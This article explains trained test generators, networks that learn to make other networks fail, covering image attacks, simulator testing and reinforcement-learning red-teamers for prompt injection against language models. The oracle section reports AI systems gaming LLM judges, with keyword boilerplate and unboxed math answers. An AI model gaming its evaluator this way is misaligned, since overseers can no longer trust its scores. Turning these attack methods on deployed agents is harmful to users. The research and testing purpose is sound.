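# Training one neural network to find another's failures: diversity and complexity of the generated test cases

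## What a trained test generator is

A trained test generator is a neural network that produces inputs on which a second neural network, the target, fails. Developers use these generators to look for faults in image classifiers, control systems and language models before the public or an attacker encounters them. Increasingly, they also use them to make training data for repairing those faults.

A third component, the oracle, decides whether the target has failed. It may be a fixed rule, a classifier or a language model acting as judge. In each training round, the generator outputs a test case, which is one input, conversation or environment for the target. The target responds, the oracle passes or fails the response, and a training algorithm adjusts the generator's weights to make cases like those the target failed more probable. If training goes well, after enough rounds most of the generator's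 output makes the target fail. The target's weights usually stay fixed, but in co-training, developers update the generator and target in turn or together.

Much of the recent literature comes from computer security and uses that field's terms. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes red teaming as the structured probing of a new system for risks, by people or by AI. Security researchers call the generator an attacker or a red-team model, and they call a target trained to resist it a defender. They call the failure rate (the share of generated cases on which the target fails) the attack success rate.

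### A classifier of road signs

Suppose the target is a classifier that takes a photograph from a car's camera and outputs the name of the sign in it. The generator's test cases are pictures of signs in varying light, weather and states of repair. Since every picture starts from a sign whose name the testers know, the oracle can simply compare that name with the classifier's output and count a mismatch as a failure.

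Suppose that 900 of 1,000 generated pictures fail, and that all 900 show a sign with the low sun behind it. The signs and the sun's angle vary, and no two pictures have many pixels in common, but they all fail for the same reason, so they make up one failure mode. The classifier may have others that the generator never reached, such as snow over the lower half of a sign. The failure rate is 90%, but coverage, the share of the target's failure modes that the cases reach, may be tiny. Nobody can compute coverage exactly without a full list of modes, which doesn't exist, so researchers use a list drawn up by hand. *AutoPI* (2026) does this for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or file to divert an AI agent from its user's task. It measures coverage as the fraction of techniques in a taxonomy that produced at least one success, so an attacker that breaks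 many scenarios with one technique gets a high failure rate but low coverage.

Some failures don't reveal a fault in the classifier, because the test case was invalid. A case is valid if the target ought to handle it and it has a well-defined correct answer. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) splits validity into two checks: whether people recognise the picture as the kind of input the classifier is meant for, and whether the generator's changes have preserved the correct label. A grey smear fails the first check. A 30 sign altered until it reads 80 passes the first but fails the second, and the oracle would wrongly mark the classifier's correct answer of "80" as a failure.

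Whether an input is a valid test case can depend on what the testers take the classifier's task to be. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a test of sign recognition on in-vehicle hardware, the classifier labelled a large decorative blue board on a real road as a direction sign with 89% confidence, far above the 60% at which the system commits to a label. The board had the blue rectangle, white text and proportions of a direction sign, but it belonged to none of the 41 classes the classifier had learned. If the task is to name those 41 signs, the board falls outside it, but if the task is to read what a car's camera sees, the correct answer is that there is no sign, and throwing the case out would hide a dangerous fault.

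Complexity is how much structure a case has. A picture of a sign in rain has one unusual condition, while one of a tilted sign in rain, half in the shadow of a lorry, has three that may interact. Complexity is different from how hard the case is for the target. The classifier got the blue board by the road wrong even though it is a very simple case.

### Fixed test sets, per-input search and GANs

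The most familiar way to test a network is with a fixed test set, which is written once and given to every target. Two classifiers tested on the same set have comparable scores. When each is tested by its own generator, a lower failure rate may mean that the classifier is more robust or that its generator was trained less well. But *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) points out that collections of attacks are limited in size, and that models trained on them quickly overfit to the patterns they contain while remaining vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. Such a model can keep scoring well on the fixed set long after it has overfit. A generator, by contrast, can change its test cases as the target changes.

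Per-input search also adapts to the target, one case at a time. It starts from a picture *x* and looks for the closest picture *x*\* that the classifier *f* labels differently (*f*(*x*\*) ≠ *f*(*x*)). *Adversarial Transformation Networks* (Baluja and Fischer, 2017) groups these methods by how they search. General-purpose optimisers are slow but powerful, a single step along the classifier's gradient (the direction in which small pixel changes most affect its output) is fast, and repeated gradient steps lie in between. Each search looks for one picture, and the work done on it doesn't help with the next. Training a generator instead looks for a single set of network weights that turns *any* starting picture into a failing one, so the generator can use regularities shared across pictures.

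A trained test generator is most likely to be confused with the generator in a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is also trained against a second network. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) calls this second network the discriminator. It sees genuine and generated samples and estimates the probability that each is genuine. People usually train a GAN to get the generator's pictures, and the discriminator is there to help train the generator. In test generation, the purpose is to learn about the second network.

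A GAN's generator and a test generator also have different optima. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that a GAN reaches its optimum when the generator's distribution equals that of the data and the discriminator, unable to tell the two apart, outputs ½ for every input. At that optimum, a GAN trained on road signs would produce ordinary signs in ordinary proportions, and a classifier would fail on them about as often as it fails on real photographs, which is too rarely for them to be much use as a test. However, the GAN's optimum requires all the variety of the data, while a generator trained only to make its target fail can reach a perfect score by repeating one failing picture.

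*Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) uses three networks: a generator that alters an image, a discriminator that judges whether the result looks real, and the target network. The generator learns from both the discriminator's judgments and the target's errors. On handwritten digits, the failure rate was 98.3% with the discriminator and 91.1% without it, under the same limit on how far pixels could change. *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) instead uses the features inside a GAN to make realistic test images for a separate classifier.

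### Amortisation

Training a generator can save computation through amortisation, which *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) describes as spreading the computation needed for optimisation over many similar problems. One trains a model to predict solutions rather than solving each problem from scratch, so the computation spent on training is shared across all later predictions. In an example from the tutorial, taken from a model that compresses images, the trained predictor handled a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds.

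Xiao and colleagues timed three ways of generating 1,000 test cases. Per-input optimisation took over three hours, a single-step gradient method took 0.06 seconds, and their trained generator took under 0.01 seconds. These times exclude training the generator. Per-input optimisation took about eleven seconds per case, so if training took a day, the generator would need to produce about 8,000 cases to save that much time. Compared with the single-step method, it would need to produce more than a billion. Speed is therefore a good reason to prefer a generator to slow, thorough search, but a poor reason to prefer it to quick search. Its advantage over the single-step method is that, once trained, it needs no access to the target network, including its gradients.

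A trained generator can become much less effective when its target changes. Baluja and Fischer trained generators to alter handwritten digits so that a classifier would read them as a chosen wrong digit. One design succeeded on 82.5% of images against the classifier it had trained on. It succeeded on 15.7% against a second classifier that differed only in its random starting weights, and on between 7.7% and 28.9% against three others. A developer who retrains the target may therefore have to retrain the generator too.

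Amos distinguishes fully amortised models, which don't evaluate the objective after training, from semi-amortised ones, which still evaluate it while computing each answer. The early image generators were fully amortised. Many recent attackers on language models are semi-amortised. For example, the attacker that Wallace and colleagues trained tries drafts on the target and revises them before submitting a final attack. Each case then takes more computation, and the method is harder to distinguish from per-input search, because training has produced a model that is skilled at searching. A single trained attacker can also serve many goals. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes an attacker that takes the goal of the attack as part of its input and is trained on a judge model's verdicts. Training improved its attacks even for goals it had not been trained on.

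### From fuzzing to production models

The oldest ancestor of the trained test generator is fuzzing, in which testers feed a program random inputs to try to make it crash. Modern fuzzers use feedback. When an input sends the program down a branch that no earlier input had taken, the popular fuzzer American Fuzzy Lop builds further inputs from it. In *A Generative Neural Network Framework for Automated Software Testing*, Joffe and Clark (2020) explain that variety matters because testers who do not know where the fault is can do no better than explore. They replaced the fuzzer's hand-made rules with a generator network trained on the inputs that caused the most unusual program behaviour. By then, testers were already using fuzzing on neural networks. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) cites DeepXplore, a testing tool from 2017, and TensorFuzz, a fuzzer from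 2018, among its predecessors.

A separate line of research began with adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that make a classifier err. Researchers studied them intensively from 2013. Early methods searched for each input individually. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) showed that this could take little computation. A single gradient step from random noise gave an image that a classifier assigned to a chosen class 75.3% of the time on average, though only 24.7% of the time for aeroplanes. Kardan and Stanley (2016), in *Fitted Learning*, trained a generator network against a fixed classifier as an alternative to direct search, and Baluja and Fischer published theirs in March 2017. Papers presented variety as an advantage of generators from the start. *NAG* (2017), for example, showed four alterations of one image to which a classifier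 gave four different wrong labels.

Language models made it possible to train generators that write open-ended text. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one model write questions for another and used a classifier to flag offensive replies, finding tens of thousands. By December 2025, OpenAI was applying the method to a product. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. OpenAI used the attacks it found to retrain the browser agent, then shipped the new version to all users. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the company used a much larger attacker in training GPT-5.6. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), published that September, OpenAI also used its latest internal attackers to check GPT-6 Astra's resistance.

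### Many failures, few kinds

*Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023), which concerns machines controlled by software, formally describes the ideal generator. Let *F* be the set of all inputs on which the system breaks a stated requirement. The ideal generator turns random noise, drawn evenly from its own input space, into test inputs that all belong to *F* and are spread evenly across it. The loop of generator, target and oracle rewards only membership in *F*. A road-sign generator that turned all noise into the same sunlit stop sign would earn full reward if the target misread that sign. Researchers call this narrowing mode collapse.

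Even a generator that sampled uniformly from *F* could miss some failure modes, because some are much smaller than others. If 99% of all failing pictures involved low sun, a uniform sample of 100 would contain about one picture of any other kind of failure, and might not include the snow-covered sign.

A trained test generator can repeat itself. In Perez and colleagues' most aggressively trained generator, 78% of the questions contained the same word, and Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a larger set of attacks may be one attack repeated. But OpenAI also found that when automated red teamers do produce novel attacks, the attacks often do not work. The central problem in training a test generator is getting test cases that are both effective and varied, so that finding more failures also means finding more kinds of failure.

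## How the generator learns from the target's failures

How a generator learns from the target's failures depends on what its developers can observe about the target. If they have the target's weights, they can calculate how to alter a test case so that the target fails. If they can only run the target and measure how close it comes to failing, they can train the generator to imitate the test cases that came closest. If they can only see whether the target passed or failed, they can train the generator with reinforcement learning.

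### Gradients through the target

An image classifier computes its output from the pixels through a chain of differentiable steps. A training algorithm can follow these steps backwards to find how each pixel affected the classifier's error, then continue into the generator to find how each generator weight affected that pixel, and adjust the weights accordingly.

AdvGAN, the three-network system that Xiao and colleagues built in 2018, works this way. Its generator takes an image *x* and outputs a change *G*(*x*), and both the target and the discriminator receive the altered image *x* + *G*(*x*). Training minimises

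loss = failure term + α × realism term + β × size term

where the developer chooses α and β. For the failure term, the generator aims at a particular wrong class, and the term is the gap between the target's highest score for any other class and its score for that one. Once the wrong class is in the lead the term is zero, so the generator gains nothing by making the error more confident. The realism term falls as the discriminator mistakes more altered images for genuine ones. The size term is max(0, ‖*G*(*x*)‖ − *c*), which means that changes smaller than an allowance *c* cost nothing. In tests on handwritten digits without the discriminator, replacing this allowance with a plain penalty on every change lowered the failure rate by about five percentage points.

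Training this way requires the target's architecture and weights. Developers who can only send images to the target and read its outputs can instead train a copy to reproduce those outputs, then pass gradients through the copy. Xiao and colleagues found that a copy trained once, on ordinary images, was unreliable, with failure rates ranging from 10.3% to 87.3% across five classifiers. Such a copy may match the target on ordinary images but not on altered ones. When the researchers alternated between updating the generator and retraining the copy on the target's outputs for the latest altered images, the rates rose to between 78.5% and 94.0%.

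The method did much worse against hardened targets. Xiao and colleagues trained generators against ordinary digit classifiers, then tested the resulting images on versions trained with adversarial examples. Only 5.6% to 18.7% of the images made those versions fail. The generators had not been trained against the hardened versions, which made defence easier. But even when a generator was trained against a published robust classifier, the classifier still labelled 88.93% of the altered digits correctly.

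Later work changed the generator's input and training objective. *AdvGAN++* (2019) gave the generator latent features, a network's internal representation of an image, and reported higher failure rates than AdvGAN. *FuzzGAN* (2022) added neuron coverage to a GAN's objective and generated whole images without a starting picture. Neuron coverage is the share of the target's neurons that a set of inputs activates above some threshold. It differs from coverage of failure modes because a case can activate new neurons without making the target fail.

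Some similar systems don't learn from the target at all. *CAGFuzz* (Zhang, Dai and Pelliccione, 2019) trained a generator on image data alone to make slightly altered copies of pictures. The system then tests each altered picture on the target and keeps it for further rounds only if it gives higher neuron coverage than the original. Such a generator can be used on many targets without retraining, but it doesn't get better at making a particular one fail.

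Passing gradients through the target works only if small changes to the input cause small, measurable changes in the output. This is true of pixels but not of text, because the generator must choose one word or another and can't alter a word slightly to follow the gradient. Driving simulators and other ordinary programs usually don't provide gradients either.

### Imitating the best tests so far

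Engineers who test control systems can often get a graded score in place of a gradient. In a test of a car's lane-keeping system, for example, the input is a road, and the requirement might be that no more than 95% of the car's body ever leaves its lane. A simulator reports the largest share that left the lane, so a road where that share was 80% came closer to causing a failure than one where it was 10%.

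Peltomäki, Spencer and Porres (2022), in *Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks for Online Test Generation for Cyber Physical Systems*, used such scores to train a generator while testing was under way. They called the algorithm WOGAN. A GAN learns by imitating examples, and at the start of testing there may be no failing tests to imitate, so WOGAN imitates the best tests found so far and gradually raises the standard. The fuller version that Peltomäki and Porres (2024), in *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems*, describe scales the score so that 0 means failure and 1 a comfortable pass. It proceeds as follows:

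1. Run 75 random tests on the system and record their scores.
2. Train a surrogate, a small neural network that predicts a test's score from the test alone, on everything in the record.
3. Draw a training batch from the record, favouring low scores. Early batches come from the best half of the recorded tests and late ones from the best tenth.
4. Train a critic and the generator on the batch. The critic is a network that learns to give the batch's tests higher values than the generator's. The gap between the two averages estimates the Wasserstein distance, the least cost of moving probability about to turn one distribution into the other. The generator's weights then change to shrink that gap.
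5. Generate candidates until one has a low enough predicted score. The threshold loosens after each rejection, so the search always ends.
6. Run the chosen candidate on the real system, add its score to the record, and retrain the networks after every third test.

The loop stops after a fixed number of runs, 300 for the driving tests and 1,500 for the others. Gradients pass only through the critic and the generator, so the target system can be a black box, as long as it is deterministic and returns a graded score.

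Step 4 is meant to keep the tests varied, since a generator that must match a varied batch can't succeed by repeating one good test. The aim is the ideal generator described earlier, which samples evenly from all failing tests. Checking whether a generator has reached that ideal would require knowing all the failing tests, so the 2024 paper measures how low the scores are and how much the inputs differ.

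In the 2022 experiment, Peltomäki and colleagues gave each method 20 two-hour sessions to find roads on which a simulated car left its lane. WOGAN ran an average of 254 tests per session, of which 31.3 failed. Random search averaged 8.7 failures in 338 tests, and Frenetic, a genetic algorithm with mutation rules specific to roads, averaged 21.5 in 201. WOGAN's failure rate was therefore about 12%, compared with about 2.6% for random search, though it had very little knowledge of roads built in. But its failing roads were less varied, with a median distance between them of 11.5, compared with 16.4 for random search and 16.9 for Frenetic. Frenetic's roads had more bends to vary, but random search used the same six-point roads as WOGAN, so WOGAN's training probably accounts for much of the difference in variety.

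The 2024 experiments tested the finished generators on a wider range of systems. One was a model of an automatic transmission, which takes throttle and brake settings as input. It must keep the car's speed below 35 for the first four seconds whenever the engine stays under 3,000 revolutions per minute. In samples of 1,500 tests, WOGAN's generators produced an average of 451.4 clusters of failing tests, while random sampling produced 4.2. The number of clusters measures surface diversity. Each test consists of 12 settings, and two tests count as dissimilar if a single setting differs by more than 5% of its range, so all 451 clusters could come from one fault in the transmission.

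WOGAN did worse on the requirement that the same car never reach a speed of 120. None of its 50 generators produced a failing test in 1,500 attempts, though half of their tests scored between about 0.10 and 0.13, much nearer to failure than random tests. Five of the seven tools in a 2023 competition found a failing test in at least eight of ten runs with the same budget. Their task was easier, since they stop at the first failing test and don't have to learn a generator.

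An inaccurate surrogate can also be worse than no surrogate. On AFC27, a benchmark based on an engine's fuel control, only 42% of the WOGAN samples contained a failing test, compared with 90% of the random samples. When Peltomäki and Porres stopped using the surrogate to filter the generator's output, WOGAN's figure rose to 96%. The generator had learned to produce failing tests, but the surrogate filtered them out because its predictions were poor near the boundary between pass and fail.

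Generating a test takes little time compared with running it. In the more realistic of two road benchmarks, one drive took 28 to 32 seconds. Each round of training took less than a tenth of a second, and finding a valid road, one that neither crosses itself nor turns too sharply, took another 3 to 9 seconds.

WOGAN depends on having many different scores, so a pass-or-fail score, which has only two values, is poorly suited to it. If most recorded tests have the same score, step 3 has no better tests to favour, and the surrogate has little to learn from. Peltomäki and Porres left out one benchmark because its score took only a few values.

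### Reinforcement learning from a verdict

When the target is a language model, the oracle often reports only whether the target followed the planted instruction. Reinforcement learning can work with this because it needs no gradient from the target. A generator that is also a language model writes its test case one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each. The training algorithm can calculate how the generator's weights affect those probabilities, so after the case is scored, it can adjust the weights to make that case more or less probable.

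The training algorithm also needs a baseline to compare each score against, because a case that makes the target fail deserves little credit if every other case did too. PPO, an older algorithm, trains a second network, often about as large as the generator, to predict this baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on teaching language models mathematics, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which replaces that network with the average score of a group of outputs. GRPO is now common in training test generators.

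In each round, the generator writes a group of cases for one goal, and each case gets a score *r* of 1 if the target failed and 0 if it didn't. The algorithm then computes each case's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

*A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose the group has eight cases and the target fails on two. The mean score is 2/8 = 0.25. The squared differences from the mean are 0.5625 for each failure and 0.0625 for each pass. Their average is 0.1875, so the standard deviation is √0.1875 = 0.433. The two cases that made the target fail each get an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and the other six each get (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The advantages in a group always add up to zero.

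Next, the algorithm changes the generator's weights to increase

average of min(*ρA*, clip(*ρ*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A*) − β × KL

*ρ* is the probability of a case under the updated generator divided by its probability under the generator that wrote it. The clip function keeps *ρ* between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, the objective stops rewarding the update once a good case has become 20% more probable, or a bad one 20% less, so a few lucky cases can't change the generator too much in one update. The last term, the KL penalty, grows as the generator's output distribution moves away from that of its starting model. *DeepSeekMath* set the penalty's weight, β, to 0.04.

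*DeepSeekMath* computes *ρ* for each token separately, but gives every token in an output the same advantage. If one phrase in a long test case caused the failure, the words around it get just as much credit. The algorithm can distinguish the phrase from those words only over many groups, as the phrase keeps appearing in successful test cases and the other words don't.

Training requires only the text of the cases and their scores, with no other access to the target. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) fully separates training from the target and uses a simplified update with no *ρ* term. It computes all the advantages beforehand, so the training program never calls the target. It also discards any case where the target or the scoring broke down, because a placeholder score would otherwise be treated as a real one.

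### When almost nothing fails

If the target passes all eight cases (every score is 0) or fails all eight (every score is 1), each score equals the mean, so every *r* − mean is zero. The standard deviation is zero too, so implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) does in its version for pass-or-fail scores. Every advantage is then zero, and the generator learns nothing about the target from this group. Only the KL penalty still affects the generator, pulling it back towards its starting model.

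Between these extremes, the strength of the signal depends on the failure rate *p*. In a large group, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)) and the average size of an advantage is 2√(*p*(1 − *p*)). This average is 0.87 when a quarter of the cases succeed, as in the worked example, and 0.20 when one in a hundred does. *Learning on the Job* (2025) uses this result to argue for training on problems that a model solves half the time, where the average reaches its maximum of 1.

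When failures are rare, most groups contain none, a problem known as sparse reward. If each case has a 1% chance of making the target fail, 92% of groups of eight will contain no failure. With 64 cases per group, the number that *DeepSeekMath* sampled for each question, the figure is 53%. But a group of 64 needs eight times as many target responses and verdicts.

Graded scores produce fewer ties. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), for example, has a judge model score both the target's response and the attack from 0 to 1. However, dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the differences. If six cases score 0.50 and two score 0.51, the advantages are the same 1.73 and −0.58 as in the worked example, though the gap may be only noise in the judge's scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, lists among the method's biases that advantages grow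 as the spread in a group shrinks. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* treats groups with a standard deviation below 0.001 as uninformative.

To measure how much sparse reward hurts training, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, trained generators to write prompt injections using GRPO with a pass-or-fail score and access only to the target's outputs. Plain GRPO produced an average failure rate of 5% over 13 sets of tasks in a target trained specifically to resist such attacks. On a separate benchmark, it produced failure rates of 61% in GPT-4.1-nano, an easier target, and 11% in GPT-5-nano. So plain GRPO works when the untrained generator already succeeds fairly often.

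They identified two causes. First, the generator learns to repeat the few cases that happened to succeed, and stops trying others before it has found an approach that works widely. This is a form of mode collapse. Second, even when successes occur, they make up too little of the update. If one case in eight succeeds, its advantage is 2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each, so half of the total push goes into making the seven unsuccessful cases less probable. Knowing that a particular wording failed gives little idea of what would have worked.

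Yin and colleagues made one change for each cause. They rewarded the generator for spreading out its choices whenever these became too narrow, and they multiplied the advantage of successful cases by up to about five when successes were rare. Together the changes raised the average failure rate from 5% to 87%. The extra weight on successes alone raised it to 9%, and the reward for spread alone raised it to 57%. It makes sense that the reward for spread helped more, because extra weight on successes has no effect until the generator produces some.

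### Learning from weaker targets

Another response to sparse reward is to learn from a target that fails more often. RL-Hammer does this by training its generator against an undefended model and a defended one at the same time. In a comparison by Yin and colleagues, RL-Hammer reached 48% on the 13 sets of tasks, far above plain GRPO but below the 87% of their own method. They suggest that it fell short because what works on an undefended model may be a poor guide to what works on a defended one.

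Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, had already used the idea on control systems, with a network that chooses test cases instead of writing them. They wanted to avoid random testing, which takes many trials to find rare failures. To be reasonably confident that a car crashes less than once in 100 million miles, its maker would have to drive it at least 100 million miles. One of their targets, a controller that keeps a simulated humanoid standing, failed about once in 110,000 episodes. Training the controller had taken 300,000 episodes, and a network that chooses test cases would need many more than that to learn from the controller's failures alone.

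Earlier in its training, though, the controller had fallen often. Uesato and colleagues used records from that training to teach a network to predict the probability of failure from an episode's starting conditions, such as the body's initial pose, and the controller's stage of training. To test the finished controller, they drew a batch of ordinary starting conditions, ran the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeated this with fresh batches until the controller fell. Every case came from the conditions the controller was meant to handle, so the search could not produce invalid ones.

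They did this for five humanoid controllers and five agents that drove a simulated car. Finding a fall took 33 episodes for the median humanoid controller, compared with 110,000 for random testing. Finding a collision took 5 episodes for the median driving agent, compared with 1,000. The humanoid search took 6 minutes instead of 77 hours, but training the predictor took another 70 minutes, so the total time fell by a factor of about 61. For driving, the factor was 27 including training.

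A simpler alternative to using a predictor is to rerun the starting conditions that caused failures during training. This often beat random testing on the humanoid, but for one of the five controllers none of the old conditions caused a fall. That controller had learned to handle those exact cases but still had the underlying weakness. A predictor can generalise to new cases of the same kind.

The predictor also reduced the number of episodes needed to estimate how often a target fails. Testing only the riskiest conditions would exaggerate the failure rate, so Uesato and colleagues sampled conditions in proportion to a power of their predicted risk, then weighted each result to cancel the bias. To get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% reliability, they needed 750 episodes for driving instead of the 11,000 needed with random testing, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid.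 Estimating the rate is harder than finding one failure, because the estimate would usually come out too low if the predictor gave a low risk to some conditions that do cause failures. The accurate estimates are therefore some evidence that the predictor had not missed any large group of failures.

This approach relies on the finished target failing in ways related to how its earlier versions failed. If training removes the old weaknesses and introduces a new one, the predictor will select the wrong tests. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running random tests alongside the ones the predictor selects, which at most doubles the amount of testing, but random tests are unlikely to find a rare new failure either.

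### The methods compared

The choice between these methods usually comes down to what the target's owner will allow and how long one run takes.

| Method | Access to the target | Cost per case | Kinds of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients through the target | Weights and architecture during training, or enough queries to build a copy | One pass forwards and backwards through the target or its copy in training; almost nothing afterwards | Images and other inputs that can change by tiny amounts |
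| Imitating the best tests (WOGAN) | Runs that return a graded score | One run, about 30 seconds in the driving simulator | Lists of numbers, from 3 to 40 in the published tests |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | Responses and a verdict on each | One response and one verdict for every case in the group | Text, or anything else that the generator samples with known probabilities |
| Learned failure predictor | Pass-or-fail records from weaker versions, and runs of the finished one | One quick prediction per candidate and one run per chosen case | Starting conditions that testers can sample, such as tracks or body poses |

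## Judging a set of generated cases: validity, diversity and coverage

All the training methods described so far push the generator to produce whatever the oracle counts as a failure. A high failure rate is therefore only useful if the cases are valid and the oracle is right. Testers need to check both before they measure variety, because invalid cases such as images of random static, no two of which are alike, can score very well on variety.

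### Meaningless inputs

A classifier labels any picture of the right size, even one that shows no recognisable object. Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020) point out in *SINVAD* that only a tiny fraction of the possible 28 × 28 greyscale images look like digits, and that most of the rest look like static. A generator that can set every pixel freely will easily find images that produce the target output but don't look like digits. Such images are unlikely to occur in use, and it is unclear what a developer should do about them.

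SINVAD avoids most invalid images by searching a smaller space. It uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks trained on ordinary images. The encoder compresses an image into a list of numbers called a latent vector, and the decoder turns the vector back into an image. Because the decoder has learned to produce digits, most vectors decode to images that look like digits. SINVAD changes one number in the vector at a time, decodes the result, runs the target on it, and keeps the change if the target's output is closer to what the testers want. Kang and colleagues ran the same search on raw pixels and on latent vectors until both reached similar scores. The pixel search produced static and the latent search produced something close to a digit, though they judged this by eye.

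*Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search* (Speth, Jasper and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to German traffic signs. Its decoder takes the name of a sign as well as a latent vector of 16 numbers, so the oracle can use that name as the expected label. The method draws a random vector, then takes 20 gradient steps that increase the classifier's error, without changing any number by more than 0.5. Across 86,000 cases, the failure rate was about 76%, compared with about 8% for random vectors without the search. For a more accurate classifier, the rates were 44% and 2%. Cases for the cyclists crossing sign failed almost every time, while only 2.6% failed for "No Entry", which has a distinctive shape and colour.

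In both systems, the VAE learns from ordinary images and a separate search finds the failures. But a trained generator could also output latent vectors and get the same protection.

That protection is partial because vectors far from the centre of the latent space can decode into unrealistic images. When Speth and colleagues drew vectors from a wider range without searching, the failure rate rose from 0% at the centre to 33% with values up to two standard deviations from it. Some of those images probably showed real but unusual conditions, but some of the extra failures may be spurious.

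Searching the latent space also excludes some valid cases, because a decoder can't generate what it never learned. If no training picture had snow on the sign, the search will not find a fault that occurs only with snow. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the decoder's images were too blurred for Speth and colleagues to test a classifier.

Rule-based checks, like the one WOGAN applies to its roads, use fewer resources. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) accepts a text attack if it has at least 20 and fewer than 1,500 characters and does not open with a stock refusal. The refusal check is needed because a generator that is itself a safety-trained language model sometimes declines to write an attack. These rules remove refusals and fragments, but a fluent message unrelated to the goal would pass.

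Human judgement is the last resort for checking validity. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) compared two automated validators with 220 human assessors on the output of five generators. The validators accepted 84% of the inputs, but the inputs did not always keep their expected label. For example, a validator that recognises road signs would accept a 30 sign altered to read 80, even though its expected label is still 30.

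Testers can get around the label problem by looking for images that two classifiers label differently. *DiffGAN* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) searches the latent space of a GAN for such images. If an image has only one correct label, at least one of the classifiers is wrong, and testers can record the disagreement without knowing which one. DiffGAN found four times as many of these images as an earlier tool in the same time, and more of them were valid. But two classifiers can also disagree about a meaningless image, and Aghababaeyan and colleagues note that human checks are often necessary and hard to scale.

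### Fooling the oracle

A valid case can still be a false success if the oracle misjudges the target's response. An optimiser can find little to exploit in a fixed rule, such as comparing the classifier's output with a known label, but it can learn to exploit the biases of a language model acting as judge.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that rewrote its own prompts to improve a judge's verdicts. The judge gave weight to certain keywords, so the system made every explanation open with boilerplate containing them. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the boilerplate added no meaning. A test generator could similarly exploit a judge by getting the target to produce a harmless reply containing words the judge associates with failure.

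Checking the judge against human labels beforehand may not prevent this. In the same work, a judge tuned on 15 code directories agreed exactly with human labels 80% of the time on those directories, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found a similar problem with judges of harmful text. Judges that had done well on ordinary text could become unreliable on replies distorted by attacks, and individual judges' scores had no consistent relation to human ratings. A trained generator makes the problem worse because it produces more of whatever the judge has passed.

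When problems have known answers, researchers can measure exploitation of a judge directly. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with a judge as the only source of reward. Every ten steps, it measured the share of answers that the judge accepted but the answer key marked wrong. It counted a given kind of exploitation as having begun when this share was at least five percentage points above its starting level in two successive measurements, which excluded errors the judge made from the start.

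As a check, the researchers built a judge that accepted any answer that lacked the usual box around the final result. In one run, the model began exploiting this at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. In another, the model produced only five unboxed answers in 76,800 attempts and never exploited the flaw. A faulty oracle may do no harm until the generator finds its flaw by chance. This also suggests that a generator trained to try more kinds of case is more likely to find flaws in the oracle as well as in the target.

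More detailed judging criteria seem to help. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* reports that rewarding a generator for a single goal, using an automatic detector, typically led to simpler attacks and more exploitation of the reward. It reports finding no significant examples of this with detailed criteria written for many different goals.

### Four generators compared

Mzoughi, Hajyahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, ran four tools on the same pictures. DeepHunter is a fuzzer that alters pictures and uses neuron coverage to decide which alterations to pursue. DeepFault identifies neurons that tend to be active when the classifier errs, then alters pictures to activate them. AdvGAN is Xiao and colleagues' trained generator, and SinVAD is Kang and colleagues' latent-space search. The researchers took 1,000 pictures that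 the classifier had labelled correctly from each of three datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes).

| Pictures | Tool | Originals with at least one failing version | Failure rate | Visible change (LPIPS) | Spread in size of change | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | DeepHunter | 71.4% | 38.2% | 0.45 | 0.64 | 2.2 |
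| Digits | DeepFault | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.17 | 0.017 | 0.2 |
| Digits | AdvGAN | 99.1% | 99.1% | 0.12 | 0.52 | 15.6 |
| Digits | SinVAD | 89.0% | 89.0% | 0.29 | 1.45 | 57.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepHunter | 72.0% | 6.0% | 0.23 | 1.81 | 46.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepFault | 90.0% | 90.0% | 0.61 | 0.51 | 1.0 |
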